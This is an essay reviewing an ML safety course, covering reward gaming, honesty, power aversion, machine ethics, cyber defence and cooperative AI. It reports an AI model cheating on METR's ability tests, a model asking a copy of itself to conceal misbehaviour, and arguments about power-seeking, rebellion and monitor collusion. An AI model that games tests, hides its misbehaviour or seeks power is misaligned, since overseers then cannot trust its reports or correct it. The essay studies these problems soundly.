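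*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* describes the idea of a detector for reward gaming as strange. It argues that an agent that games its reward is doing exactly what its programmers told it to do, so the fault lies in the goal. A detector would only measure how well the programmers had specified the goal.

Woodside answered with an example. Developers might have a good but expensive measure, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and a cheaper substitute, such as a neural network that predicts their answers. A detector that flags when the predictions diverge from the answers, without asking the people every time, would be very useful. In a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks suggested a similar experiment, in which an agent learns from rewards assigned by a neural network and is then evaluated on the true rewards. If it does well only on the network's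 rewards, it is probably gaming them.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues support Woodside. The same reward for speed worked well with small networks and badly with large ones, so a detector's results depended on the agent as well as the goal. In most of their settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even in agents that were gaming the proxy, so a programmer who checked the correlation would have found nothing wrong.

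*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into a definition. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that an ordinary "base" policy meets. For example, speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Gaming, or "reward hacking" in the paper's terms, occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The definition separates gaming from bad specification, because a reward with no connection to the true goal does not count as a proxy.

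The objection still has force as to where proxy gaming belongs. A detector shows that something has gone wrong, but producing a better goal is alignment work. The course's arrangement makes sense for a lecture on methods, where students need to know about anomaly detection first. It is less satisfactory as a classification, since a student could finish the alignment lectures without studying the most familiar way for a goal to fail. The last block partly makes up for this by listing proxy gaming among the existential hazards.

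Later research has used the comparison with a trusted policy to prevent gaming as well as detect it. Laidlaw and colleagues train an agent to maximise:

proxy reward − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy's, σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The penalty is stronger when the proxy is poorer, with λ equal to 0.8σ when r is 0.6 but only about 0.3σ when r is 0.95. The 2022 detectors compared the actions of two policies, while this penalty also compares the situations the policies lead to. In four settings, including the earlier study's traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations, it achieved higher true reward than penalties on actions alone.

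The method relies on one particular proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead considers every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and trains the agent for the worst of them. This is again adversarial training, but the attacker chooses a reward instead of a picture. In five environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case results than agents trained by the earlier method. The guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations the trusted policy also encounters, so it gives little protection to an agent that must do something new. Developers also have to assume a value for r.

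### Cheating on a test of ability

An evaluation of a language model in June 2026 shows how gaming can interfere with monitoring itself. METR (2026), which tests AI models' abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

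The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, at least as far as METR could detect. By cheating METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how the testers score such runs:

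| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and any cheating that the testers miss still counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

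Here the test score is the proxy and the model's real ability is the target. In its entry on emergent capabilities, the paper assumed that researchers could find out what a model can do if they looked carefully enough, and it covered proxy gaming in another section. With GPT-5.6 Sol, testers had to detect the gaming before they could measure the ability, which is a good practical argument for teaching the two topics together. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which gives the reviewer's objection some support. But some of the strategies broke the rules of the task, so the model was not simply following instructions.

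METR found it partly reassuring that the model cheated so openly. If OpenAI's monitoring catches this much, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide them. A future model with far fewer visible faults might therefore be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says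 this changed none of its conclusions.

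## Alignment, from human values to hazards inside the model

Monitoring can reveal that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. Alignment research tries to give it a better one, or at least to make a wrong one less dangerous. The paper's definition of alignment stresses better goals, while the course's stresses reducing the danger. The course also moves honesty from monitoring to alignment, expands power-seeking from a single sentence to a planned lecture, and covers three of the paper's alignment problems in one lecture on machine ethics.

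### How stand-in goals fail

Hendrycks and colleagues start with the companies that will choose the goals of powerful models. Some companies have destroyed rain forests, told customers that cigarettes were healthy or invaded their users' privacy for profit. Making companies pay for such damage would help, but the economy would still roughly maximise material wealth, which is only one of the things people value. They then set this social problem aside and describe four things that could go wrong even if someone chose ideal goals.

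Goals are hard to specify. A video site can easily measure clicks and watch time, but not whether its users' lives are going well. Value learning is the attempt to train models to estimate things like wellbeing, fairness and what people deserve, so that companies and policymakers can pursue better goals.

Goals are also hard to optimise, even when they are well specified. Suppose an assistant can suggest an evening of videos, which raises its user's wellbeing by 3 units that night but lowers it by 1 unit on each of the next five days. It can also suggest exercise, which lowers wellbeing by 1 unit that night but raises it by 1 on each of the next five days. An assistant that optimises only for that night picks the videos, although they total −2 over the six days and exercise totals 4. One that optimises for all six days picks exercise, but its developers have to wait six days for the result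 of every test. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls this second problem translating values into action. It also points out that sociopaths can know what is right without being inclined to do it, so a model's moral knowledge may not affect its behaviour.

Stand-in goals are brittle because models can game them, as the boat-racing agent did, and because circumstances change. If most people spent their days talking to chatbots, a goal written before then might give poor guidance. Value clarification would use models to help people think through such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training models to predict which philosophy papers will be influential, or to simulate how people deliberate and revise conflicting values until the values are consistent.

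Finally, goals can have consequences that neither the designer nor the model was aiming for, just as industrialisation changed the climate without its engineers wanting that. To address this, the paper recommends agents that prefer reversible actions, leave things alone when their value is unclear, obey constraints, and balance many values so that no single one dominates.

### The two definitions

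"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines alignment as building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". Hendrycks instead defines it in his 2022 post on open problems as reducing inherent model hazards, which are "hazards that result from models (explicitly or operationally) pursuing the wrong goals". The course used the first definition on its opening slide and the second in its announcement.

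The words in brackets cover two kinds of failure. A model explicitly pursues a wrong goal when its designers specified the wrong one. It operationally pursues a wrong goal when the specified goal is right but the system works towards something else. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare the second kind to a company that divides its work among departments, one of which gains power and steers the company away from its original purpose.

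The newer definition did not come from nowhere. A footnote in the paper's appendix already describes alignment as making systems "inherently less hazardous". But the two definitions lead to different verdicts on particular cases:

| Case | "Represent and safely optimize human values" | "Reduce inherent model hazards" |
|---|---|---|
| A video site's model maximises watch time and makes users miserable | Alignment failure | Alignment failure |
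| A chatbot lies to win its users' approval | Mainly a monitoring problem | Alignment failure |
| An agent gathers more power than its task needs | One unintended consequence among many | Alignment failure |
| An assistant refuses every request, however harmless | Alignment failure, since it serves no human value | Little or no hazard |
| People have not worked out which values a model should pursue | Part of alignment | Part of alignment only if it leads to a wrong goal |

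The fourth case shows the main weakness of the course's definition, which is that a developer could satisfy it by making a model useless. But the definition works well for a course built on experiments, because a researcher can test whether a model lies without first settling what human values are. It is hard to know when a model has represented those values correctly.

### Honesty

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues treated honesty as a monitoring problem because people can supervise a model better if its answers reflect what it does and does not understand. Language models at the time often made up fluent explanations, changed them when someone asked again, and sometimes gave worse answers than they were capable of. The paper's entry on honesty also covered truthfulness, and its remedies included training models not to repeat common misconceptions.

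The 2022 texts distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if it asserts only what it internally represents as true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. A model that has learned it is Sydney and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong. A model that has learned it is Canberra and answers "Sydney" is lying. A misinformed model might also answer "Canberra" to mislead, and its answer would be true but dishonest.

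Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer honesty to truthfulness as a research goal because a model can become more truthful just by becoming more capable. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions but lies about 20 of them when a prompt tells it to sell a product, so it gives 50 true answers. Its developers then teach it more facts, so that it knows 90 of the answers, but it still lies about 20 and gives 70 true answers. Anyone who measured only truthfulness would report a large improvement in safety, even though the model lies as often as before.

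By this standard, "inverse scaling" is slightly out of place in the course's lecture on honesty, where the *Schedule* lists it. Inverse scaling occurs when larger models do worse on a task. In the paper's example, larger language models repeat more misconceptions. This makes them less truthful, but they are dishonest only if they internally represent the misconceptions as false.

The case for moving honesty to alignment is that a model able to deceive people could hide its plans until they can no longer stop it, which makes dishonesty a hazard in the model as well as an inconvenience for its supervisors. But Hendrycks describes two kinds of honesty research, training models to be honest and detecting when their outputs contradict their internal representations. The first fits well under alignment because it changes the model, while the second would ordinarily be classed as monitoring.

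The reviewer in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* noticed this and thought the lecture was closer to interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. A commenter on the review agreed that truthful AI "could easily go into monitoring". The reviewer also didn't understand how a language model had come to "lie" in one of the lecture's examples. Woodside replied only that the research behind the example was still under review and not yet public, and didn't address where honesty belongs.

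Later experiments suggest that the two kinds of research are hard to keep apart. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, collected settings in which models make statements they believe to be false, then tried to make the models honest and to detect their lies. The best techniques were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning, or further training, on general examples of not deceiving people. A digest of that month's research, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), gives figures for what appears to be the same study:

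| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% of responses honest, on average |
| Fine-tuning for honesty | 52% honest |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | 65% honest |
| Asking a model whether its own statement was true | Lie detection AUROC of 0.82 |
| Asking a model fine-tuned for honesty | Lie detection AUROC of 0.88 |

The best lie detector was a model that had been trained for honesty, so progress in alignment also modestly improved monitoring. Methods that look for signs of truth inside the network did worse than simply asking a model, which is a setback for the approach Hendrycks described in 2022, when researchers were trying to find clusters of true and false statements inside models. The tests used settings in which models tend to lie, so the 27 per cent is not an estimate of how honest they are in everyday use. Even with the best treatment, about a third of the responses remained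 dishonest.

Another study, summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, found that more intelligent models are not necessarily more honest and that neither of two interventions fully prevented dishonesty. This means ordinary progress in AI is unlikely to make models honest, which supports the decision to treat honesty as a safety problem in its own right.

Honesty also offers limited protection against dangerous goals. One of the criticisms Hendrycks collects is that developers who select strongly for powerful, honest models might get models that tend to gain the upper hand without representing this tendency. Such a model could honestly deny that it was seeking power.

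### Power aversion

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers power-seeking in one sentence, near the end of its entry on unintended consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues write that goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking sometimes emerge in systems, and that researchers could try to detect and reduce them. In 2022 Hendrycks made this a separate problem and gave it the top grade for both importance and neglectedness.

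The basic argument is that power is useful for almost any goal. For example, a robot at a fork in a path might have one possible outcome on the left and a choice of three on the right. If a designer assigns values to the four outcomes at random, the best one is on the right three times out of four. For most goals, the robot therefore does better by turning right, where it has more options. If the outcome on the left is that someone switches the robot off, it does better for most goals by avoiding being switched off.

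*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post, makes this kind of argument formally for Markov decision processes, mathematical models of step-by-step choice. In May 2023 its author added a note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The example of the robot at the fork is unrealistic in the same way, because the robot knows its reward and always picks the best option, while a trained network may do neither. The author's later work dropped the assumption of optimal choice, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the limits of such results. The theorems give a reason to look for power-seeking in trained models, but only experiments can show how common it is.

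The lack of such experiments had delayed the course's lecture on power aversion, for which the *Schedule* lists ways of formalising social, economic and governmental power, and power penalties. A simple penalty could work like this:

Score = task value − β × (power gained − power needed)

Suppose a purchasing agent needs 1 unit of power, a small budget, to do its job. Staying within this budget produces a task value of 10. Taking control of all the company's accounts gives the agent 6 units of power and produces a task value of 12. With β at 0.5, the 5 units of excess power lower the second plan's score to 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.5, so the agent stays within its budget.

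If a more capable agent could use the accounts to reach a task value of 14, the second plan would score 11.5 and the penalty would fail. The company would have to raise β above 0.8. This is why Hendrycks expects power aversion to get harder as models improve. The penalty also covers only the kinds of power that the company measures. If the measure counts money but not passwords, the agent can collect passwords without penalty, which is a new case of proxy gaming.

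Power penalties are meant to stop models from gaining power they don't need. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead proposes training models so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them than the last. For instance, a model that values x dollars at √x would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, but the model values it at only 5, compared with 6.3 for the certain payment.

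Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 per cent chance of seizing $1 million by rebelling, and its developers offer it $50,000 not to. A model that maximizes the average amount it receives would rebel, since the attempt is worth $100,000 on average. The risk-averse model values the attempt at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the payment at about 224, so it takes the payment. The proposal still depends on training that produces this risk aversion, and on the model believing that its developers will pay. It clearly fits the course's definition of alignment more easily than the paper's, because it would make the model less dangerous even though the model's goal could be just as wrong as before and it would represent human values no better.

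### Machine ethics

The paper's original idea of alignment remains mainly in the lecture on machine ethics, the attempt to make models act ethically. Besides the three problems from the paper, the lecture covers ethical theories and the "moral parliament", according to the *Schedule*. Hendrycks describes machine ethics as an alternative way of formulating alignment as a whole, so it is a little odd that it is one lecture out of three.

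Value learning in the lecture uses comparisons. People find it hard to say how pleasant an experience is on a scale of 1 to 10 but can usually say which of two they would prefer. A standard method gives each experience a score U and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If experiences A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A's score is higher by 2, the probability is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices. The model can then score experiences that nobody has compared.

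The same mathematics can teach a model which summaries or film recommendations people like. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers against this because people prefer smarter models, so training on such preferences makes models more capable in general. They recommend modelling lasting values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the special obligations of parents. This recommendation is narrower than value learning in the paper. It largely excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, although many people regard that as alignment work.

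The moral parliament is for cases where ethical theories disagree. Suppose an AI medical assistant gives 45 seats to a theory based on wellbeing, 35 to one based on duties and 20 to one based on fairness, and is considering telling a frightened patient a comforting lie. The members for wellbeing vote in favour and the others against, so the proposal fails by 55 votes to 45. If the assistant had followed only its leading theory, it would have lied. Hendrycks hopes that such a parliament would be harder to game than a single theory, could ask people for help when it is unsure, and might restrain a dangerous AI faster than people could. It would need careful rules, because under a simple majority vote a theory with 51 seats could outvote all the others combined.

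Value clarification remained, although it hardly suits an empirical course. Under the heading on current research, Hendrycks wrote only "Nothing." The goal also became narrower. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed building systems to work out what people would value after long deliberation. A year later, Hendrycks rejected general-purpose systems for this because they would greatly advance AI's ability to do any kind of research. He asked instead for models that are better than people only at moral philosophy. It is not obvious that anyone could build such a model without also building a general-purpose one.

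*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* praises the lecture's overview of ethical theories but questions how the theories relate to practical safety. The reviewer writes that many ML systems already behave like utilitarians in that they maximise something, but what they maximise is their own reward, and nobody knows how to direct them towards what people care about. The lecture's main examples were ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that records how morally an agent acts. The reviewer thought both looked like complicated pattern recognition on labelled data, and Woodside did not respond.

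The objection is fair when applied to ETHICS alone, since a model may label lying as wrong and still lie. The paper's remark about sociopaths makes much the same point. The best answer is the "artificial conscience", a model with moral knowledge that checks another agent's proposed actions and blocks the bad ones. Its pattern recognition can then affect the agent's behaviour even if the model doesn't care about morality. But the agent also has a reason to look for harmful actions that the conscience fails to recognise, so the conscience has to be robust against attack.

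Hendrycks also lists the criticism that ethics is too unsettled to hand over to machines, so they should learn people's preferences instead. He notes that modelling preferences still means adopting an ethical theory, preference utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that best satisfies what people want. A more practical criticism he lists is that few ML researchers have studied ethics, so some may do poor work that becomes influential.

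### Side effects and corporate incentives

"Unintended consequences" is the only one of the paper's technical alignment problems without an obvious successor in the course. The course does cover some parts of it. Power-seeking has its own lecture, and the idea of balancing many values reappears in the moral parliament. But no lecture title or listed topic covers reversible actions or minimising side effects.

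Low grades don't explain why unintended consequences was dropped. In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it two dots for importance, three for neglectedness and one for tractability, but value clarification had the same grades and stayed. The guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika suggests a likelier reason. It says that a better model of the world makes an agent less likely to cause unintended consequences, and that planning further ahead could help it avoid irreversible actions. If so, ordinary progress may solve part of the problem, and work on it risks advancing general capabilities. Neither Hendrycks nor Mazeika gives this as the reason, however.

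The omission matters because a model can do serious damage without lying, seeking power or holding bad values. For example, a cleaning robot that throws away a box of old letters can't undo the mistake, even if it is honest enough to admit it afterwards.

The argument about corporate incentives is also missing from the alignment lectures, but a related one appears in the closing block. According to Center for AI Safety slides from the course, competition encourages people to give up control over AI and favours AI agents that deceive, protect themselves and seek power. The paper warned that a company would choose a bad goal for its model, whereas the slides claim that natural selection makes some misalignment inevitable whatever goals companies choose. The newer argument is more alarming, but the slides place less emphasis on the simpler possibility that a model does just what a badly motivated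 company wants.

Under the course's definition, such a model is still misaligned if its goal is wrong, but the definition does not specify who decides which goals are wrong. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" at least raised this problem by noting that a company's goals may differ from the public's.

### Where robustness ends and alignment begins

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* asks why a model would not be aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to use, and suggests that the goals may have been wrong from the start. That is correct, and it is why there are two areas. A model can robustly pursue a wrong goal, or fail when conditions change even though its designers chose the right one.

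Three hypothetical AI systems are dispatching ambulances during a flood. The first system's designers rewarded it for keeping calls short. The other two systems' designers rewarded them for saving lives, but trained them only in ordinary conditions.

| What the system learned to do | On an ordinary day | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Keep calls short | Cuts off callers with complicated problems | Still cuts them off |
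| Save lives, using a road map | Works well | Sends ambulances down flooded roads |
| Arrive quickly, which usually saves lives | Works well | Sends boats to the nearest callers instead of those in most danger |

The first system is robust but badly aligned. Training it on a thousand simulated floods would not help, because it would still learn to keep calls short. The second has the right goal but cannot achieve it in a flood, so its problem is robustness.

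The third is harder to classify because it is still competent and its designers rewarded the right thing, but it learned a goal that matched the reward only in ordinary conditions. A commenter on the review thought this distinction between losing an ability and losing a goal was important, and wrote that the course does not discuss it.

The paper and the later definitions classify such cases differently. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats them as failures of robustness, warning that extreme events could lead a model with well-chosen objectives to pursue the wrong ones. In 2022 Hendrycks defined robustness as dealing with hazards from outside the model, and alignment as dealing with hazards from the model itself. Under those definitions the flood is a robustness problem, but the third system is misaligned because the goal of arriving quickly is inside the model, which pursues the wrong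 thing in operation.

The remedy suggests that this is a robustness problem. The designers already reward saving lives, so they need to train the system on floods and other emergencies in which the nearest caller is not the one in most danger, rather than improve the reward. The remedy is probably the more useful guide for a researcher deciding what to do next, but the source of the hazard matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the system with more power, because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck on a flooded road.

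## Systemic safety and the setting around AI systems

Systemic safety deals with failures that come from the setting around an AI system. For example, an ambulance dispatching system can have the right goal and be trained for every kind of flood, but still fail because an intruder has taken over its servers or panicking officials have given it bad orders. The paper named two research problems in this area, cyber defence and better-informed decisions. The course added cooperation among AI systems and widened the area's purpose from protecting AI systems to preparing the world for them.

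### Insecure and turbulent settings

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ML systems are more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong ends, when the setting around them is "insecure or turbulent". Their example is the Cold War, when misunderstandings and political turbulence led to several close calls even though nuclear weapons were reliable. More reliable weapons would not have removed that danger.

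Unsolved Problems in ML Safety proposes cyber defence to address insecurity and better-informed decisions to address turbulence. The Cold War is good evidence that a reliable technology can be unsafe, but it doesn't show that ML tools can calm a crisis.

### Cyber defence

An attacker can take control of a model through the ordinary software around it. Some models may also be too dangerous to spread, so their developers need secure computers to store them on. Hendrycks and colleagues expected ML to make cyberattacks in general faster, stealthier and easier to launch. Hacking required specialised skills in 2021, and they warned that a large model fine-tuned for hacking could sharply lower that barrier.

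Security works largely by making attacks cost more than they are worth. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour, succeeds once in 100 attempts, and brings in $500,000 when it succeeds. The average attempt brings in $5,000, so the attacker loses money. If a model cuts the cost to $100, the average attempt makes a profit of $4,900. To make the attack unprofitable again, defenders would have to cut the success rate more than fiftyfold, to below one in 5,000.

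The paper proposes using ML to defend against cyberattacks. A model could flag a program that sends data when it shouldn't, recognise disguised malicious code, predict the next phase of an attack, or both find and patch a flaw. The *Schedule* lists similar topics for the course's lecture: intrusion detection, the detection of malicious programs, automated patching, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected inputs to see what breaks.

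Fuzzing is an awkward choice for a paper that recommends clearly defensive techniques, because a fuzzer finds flaws that a defender can repair or an attacker can exploit. The result depends on which of them acts first. An intrusion detector favours the defender more, although an attacker with a copy could practise evading it. Hendrycks later drew the line between detectors, which he supports, and automated pentesters, programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

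In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called the severity of the cyber risk speculative, while noting that neural networks were rapidly learning to write code. The severity is less speculative in 2026. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours. That figure is uncertain, and completing a long coding task is not the same as breaking into a system, but a model that can do a day's programming has much of the skill that attackers once had to learn or hire.

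### Forecasts and advice for leaders

The work on decision-making is meant for the people who direct powerful AI systems, such as political leaders and military commanders. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two tools. A forecasting model would estimate the probability of events in the coming months or years, such as an epidemic or a border conflict, using more sources than a person could read. An advisory model would show leaders what they had missed, such as similar past cases, how often those ended badly, and other options. The course covers the advisory work under the name "brainstorming".

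Hendrycks gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a moment when leaders have little time and act on gut feeling. He also gives an example from AI, where a company may rush out an unsafe system because it wrongly believes its rivals are ahead. A better forecast could remove that reason to rush.

Researchers can test a forecasting model on past events by giving it only data from before each one. But the most important events are rare. If a certain kind of crisis has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten years of records contain no such crisis. In that case, a model that always forecasts 0 per cent gets a better Brier score than one that correctly forecasts 2 per cent.

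Hendrycks lists this problem among his criticisms, noting that testing skill at predicting extreme events would need decades of data. He also lists Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more vulnerable to extreme events. The reading list for the later eight-week version of the course includes two papers on this theme. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had already warned in 2021 that leaders might rely too much on a good forecasting tool, or take more risks because they had one.

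The reviewer in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* found the lecture on decision-making too similar to the one on interpretable uncertainty. Both are about making probabilities trustworthy, but they serve different people. Interpretable uncertainty helps an operator decide whether to overrule a model, while decision-making tools help a leader judge what a rival country is likely to do. The reviewer also could not find where the lecture on decision-making developed its claims that such tools could protect against extremely persuasive AI and help people use future technology more wisely. This complaint is harder to answer, and Woodside did not comment on it.

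The course teaches decision-making first, which is a little surprising. In 2022 Hendrycks gave decision-making and cyber defence the same grades for importance and neglectedness, but he considered cyber defence more tractable because forecasting was still "fairly outside the capabilities of current models". His post also puts cyber defence first.

### From protecting systems to preparing the world

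"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines systemic safety as using ML to address hazards in the surroundings that could make ML systems fail or lead people to misuse them. In August 2022, the Center for AI Safety instead described the area as a way to help the world cope better with the development of AI, by improving things like decision-making and safety culture. A model that helped a government plan for job losses from automation would fit this later description well, but it would hardly fit the paper's definition because it wouldn't make any AI system less likely to fail.

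None of the three lectures has safety culture in its title or listed topics. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it in the paper's conclusion. They point out that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because they assume bridges are safe, and they want ML researchers to create the same expectation. Creating that expectation is hard to turn into an ML experiment, which may be why the course names safety culture as an aim but has no lecture on it.

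Hendrycks had stated the purpose more bluntly in his 2022 post, which described systemic safety as using AI to further "longtermist or EA goals". Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The Center left this wording out of its description of the area, probably so that the course would appeal to ML researchers who did not share those commitments.

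The purpose became broader still in Hendrycks's later textbook. Its section *Systemic Safety* includes using AI to counter engineered pandemics and disinformation as well as cyberattacks, all threats that progress in AI could make worse. This work is valuable, but the broader purpose makes it harder to say what falls outside the area. Under the paper's definition, a researcher could at least ask which ML system a project would protect.

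The paper and the course both focus on technical work. Hendrycks and colleagues call policy and governance "integral to safe deployment" and acknowledge the limits of technical solutions, but they concentrate on ML research because they expect most of their readers to be technical. The course is limited to empirical ML and has no lecture on policy. The 2022 post it draws on discusses regulation mainly as something that better forecasts could improve.

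The paper also named two possible additions to systemic safety: tools to help regulators audit the ML industry, and ML that helps people or systems cooperate. Only cooperation became a lecture, although audit tools would have connected more directly to policy.

### Cooperative AI and the stag hunt

The Center added cooperative AI because a world with many AI systems could turn out badly even if each system were aligned. Hendrycks describes an extreme case in which each superintelligence is fully aligned with one person, yet they and their owners still end up in a conflict that none of them wanted.

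The lecture uses ideas from game theory, including the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch hares alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), an optional reading in the eight-week version, gives the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hares |
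|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hares** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares gets 2 instead of 3. If both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 1. Neither hunter gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria, even though both hunters do better when they hunt the stag together.

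Whether A should hunt the stag depends on how much A trusts B. If A thinks that B will hunt the stag with probability q, the expected payoffs are:

Stag: 3q

Hares: 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

The stag is the better choice only if q is more than one half. So two hunters who would both prefer the stag may hunt hares because each doubts that the other will hunt the stag.

Two AI systems that manage neighbouring power grids can face the same choice as the hunters, even if each is perfectly aligned with its own customers. In a storm, both regions keep their lights on if both systems share their reserve power, but a system that shares alone uses up its reserve and its region goes dark. With the same payoffs, if each system estimates a 40 per cent chance that the other will share, both hold back and each region gets 1 instead of 3. Either system would share if it gave equal weight to the neighbouring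 customers, because the total for the two regions is 6 or 2 if it shares, depending on what the other does, and always 2 if it doesn't. Making it serve its own customers more faithfully would not help.

This is one reason to study what the *Schedule* calls "cooperative dispositions", which for Hendrycks include an interest in others achieving their goals. Cooperation also gets harder with more systems. Suppose a plan works only if all ten systems share, and each system estimates that each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of sharing. The chance that all nine others share is then only 39 per cent, so each system holds back.

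Clifton distinguishes two obstacles to cooperation. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with someone who doesn't, compared with both refusing. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting someone who cooperates, compared with both cooperating. In the stag hunt, fear is 1 − 0 = 1 and greed is 2 − 3 = −1, so a believable promise to cooperate may be enough to solve the problem. In Clifton's version of the prisoner's dilemma, fear and greed are both 1, so each player does better by refusing whatever the other does. A promise won't solve this, but a fine of more than 1 for refusing would make cooperating better in every case.

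A fine requires someone with the power to punish. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in an online course, points out that this power can support social norms but can also be used for extortion. AI systems could also cooperate against people, for example if a monitor helped hide the mistakes of the model it was supposed to watch. The *Schedule* lists this kind of problem as "collusion externalities". Hendrycks thinks that honesty and transparency would make cooperation easier and collusion harder.

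Hendrycks also hopes that a group of cooperative AI systems could restrain one that seeks power. The group would need to be more powerful than that system, which he argues is possible even if the system is smarter than any member of the group. He reasons that greater intelligence does not automatically bring control over others, just as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. He concedes that a single bad actor who is smarter than the others can still have an outsized effect.

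*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* praises the lecture as relevant to disasters involving many AI systems, but questions why AI would solve problems in game theory better than economists do. This is a fair objection to using AI as an adviser on cooperation, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the subject, in which AI systems are the players and their developers can influence how they behave.

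In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that cooperation might emerge as a research area within systemic safety. It now has its own courses, including an eight-week introduction planned for July and August 2026, which NataliaFA advertised on behalf of the Cooperative AI Foundation. After the opening unit of the Foundation's curriculum, *What is Cooperative AI?*, students should be able to explain why alignment may not be enough when there are many agents. The Center made the same argument in 2022.

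### Whether systemic safety is a barrier

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* accepts that a stronger safety culture makes systems safer overall, but does not accept that systemic safety is a separate barrier against hazards. Woodside's reply about stolen secrets and hijacked models holds for computer security, which attackers have to get past, but not for political forecasting, since a hazard can cause harm without getting past a forecast.

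But something can reduce risk without being a barrier. Suppose a company has three independent barriers, each of which stops 90 per cent of the hazards that reach it, so one hazard in 1,000 gets through. In a crisis, its managers shorten the tests and overwork the staff. Each barrier now stops only 70 per cent, so 27 in 1,000 get through. Advice that kept the managers calm would prevent 26 of those 27 failures without stopping any hazard directly.

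The objection therefore applies more to the paper's Swiss cheese diagram, which shows systemic safety as one more layer, than to the research itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid the problem by treating systemic hazards as a separate category, and STAMP avoids it by counting managers among a system's controllers.

### Cyber defence and human values

The reviewer also asked how better cyber defence would help align AI with human values, and whether ML safety was about powerful AI with the wrong goals or about stopping criminals from hijacking AI. Woodside replied in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that even if one developer is responsible, others might steal its models and use them irresponsibly, which could contribute to a crisis with misaligned AI and even an existential catastrophe.

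Woodside assumes that who holds a model affects how dangerous it is, so the reply can work without showing that cyber defence gives the model better values. One of the criticisms Hendrycks collects is that, on the contrary, a model will be about equally safe or unsafe in anyone's hands, so time spent on security is wasted.

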